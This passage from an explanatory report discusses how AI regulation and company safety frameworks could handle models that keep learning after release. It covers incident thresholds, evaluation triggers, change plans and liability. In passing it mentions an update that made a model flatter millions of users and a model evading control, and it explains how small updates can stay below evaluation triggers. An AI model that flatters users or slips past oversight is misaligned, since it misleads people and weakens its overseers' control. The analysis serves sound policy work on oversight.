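The risk assessments cover only extreme harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An update that made a model flatter millions of people, as one to GPT-4o did, would fall outside this definition even if it harmed many of them in separate incidents.

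Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. At Cursor's pace, a developer could ship 72 more checkpoints in 15 days.

### Triggers in company frameworks

SB 53 lets each company set its own trigger, so the wording of company safety frameworks matters. Early frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contained unusually precise triggers, mostly based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, so the table shows possible kinds of trigger, not current policy. It assumes 4.8 updates a day, each adding 0.01% of the model's original training compute.

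| Framework | Trigger for a new evaluation | Live updates before it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute doubles | 10,000 (nearly 6 years) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Effective compute rises sixfold | 50,000 (about 29 years) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Three months of fine-tuning progress | about 440 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute rises fourfold | 30,000 (about 17 years) |
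| Anthropic, October 2024 | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | about 880 |

A stream of small updates could stay below every compute trigger for years, even though small amounts of training can have large effects. In one of the studies described earlier, ten harmless examples were enough to weaken a model's safety training, and training on them took negligible compute.

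OpenAI also promised in its 2023 framework to run evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability. A capability trigger has to measure change from the last fully evaluated version, because small gains, like small losses, can add up without any checkpoint differing much from the previous one.

Elapsed time is therefore the only one of the three triggers that small updates cannot avoid, but a fault can be in service for months before the next evaluation is due. A sensible framework would probably use all three, with compute and capability both measured from the last fully evaluated version. Whichever trigger prompts it, an evaluation would catch flattery only if it included behaviour tests.

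### Whether rules for finished models can work for learning ones

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that some AI regulation treats a model as a finished product and may fail when models keep changing. Compute thresholds are useful because training compute roughly predicts ability. If models gained abilities through use, that prediction would become unreliable, and regulators could no longer tell which models to watch. An audit at release can show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a drug company or university lab might later add that ability gradually and unintentionally. If every user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks could end regulation aimed at particular models.

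Mint's columnist makes the same case about small models, arguing that they could become far more capable than their size suggests without ever reaching a threshold. He cites work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model with one billion weights solved none of a set of test puzzles at first, but more than 70% after training on notes it had written itself. The gain is large, but it was on a narrow kind of task and doesn't show that such a model could acquire dangerous skills in the same way.

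Supporters of the existing approach can reply that some regulators no longer assume that a model is finished. The FDA reviews a plan for change, the EU lets providers of learning systems document changes in advance, and the Commission expects continuous risk assessment of the largest models. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may control how developers allow their models to change, much as a change plan does.

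The reply is fairly strong for pooled updates like Cursor's, because the developer computes one checkpoint at a time and can test it. A regulator could therefore require a fixed gate, a comparison with a reference version and a full review at set intervals. Feng and colleagues' approval policies show that such a gate can have known error rates when the mix of cases is stable.

Change plans would be harder to write for a general chatbot than for a medical device. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The manufacturer of a device that detects blocked blood vessels can check its results against correct diagnoses, but a change such as "become more helpful to users" is neither specific nor easy to verify. A workable plan for a chatbot might instead list behaviors that must not change, such as refusing dangerous requests and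 being honest with vulnerable users, and limit how far the model may move from a reference version. Rare failures would still be hard to catch under such a plan.

The reply is much weaker for models that learn for one person or firm. The FDA allows the same device to adapt differently at different hospitals, but the manufacturer must say which local conditions justify a change. Each hospital also has fewer cases to test with. A regulator could approve the learning procedure instead, using the trajectory tests that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, but those methods are still largely untried. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring every copy would raise privacy concerns.

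Separate copies also make it unclear who should pay for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the fault unintentionally and may be unable to detect it. Rules aimed at AI companies' own conduct are also hard to apply here, because the harmful change happened after the developer had taken its precautions.

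A Mint columnist proposes holding businesses that deploy learning models strictly liable, regardless of the precautions they took. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning, and once they had done so, their liability would end. He compares developers with electricity companies, which are not responsible for wiring beyond the customer's meter.

The comparison with electricity is not very convincing, although the threat of liability would make businesses careful about adopting such models. A power company doesn't control the wiring in a customer's house, whereas the developer of a learning model usually chooses the reward, the size of each update and the limits on how far the weights may move. The developer also knows far more than an insurance agent about how to test the result. It would be fairer to hold the developer liable for faults that its learning procedure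 makes likely, and the business liable for what it deliberately taught the model. Courts would then need records of each version and the data behind it, which developers also need for rollback.
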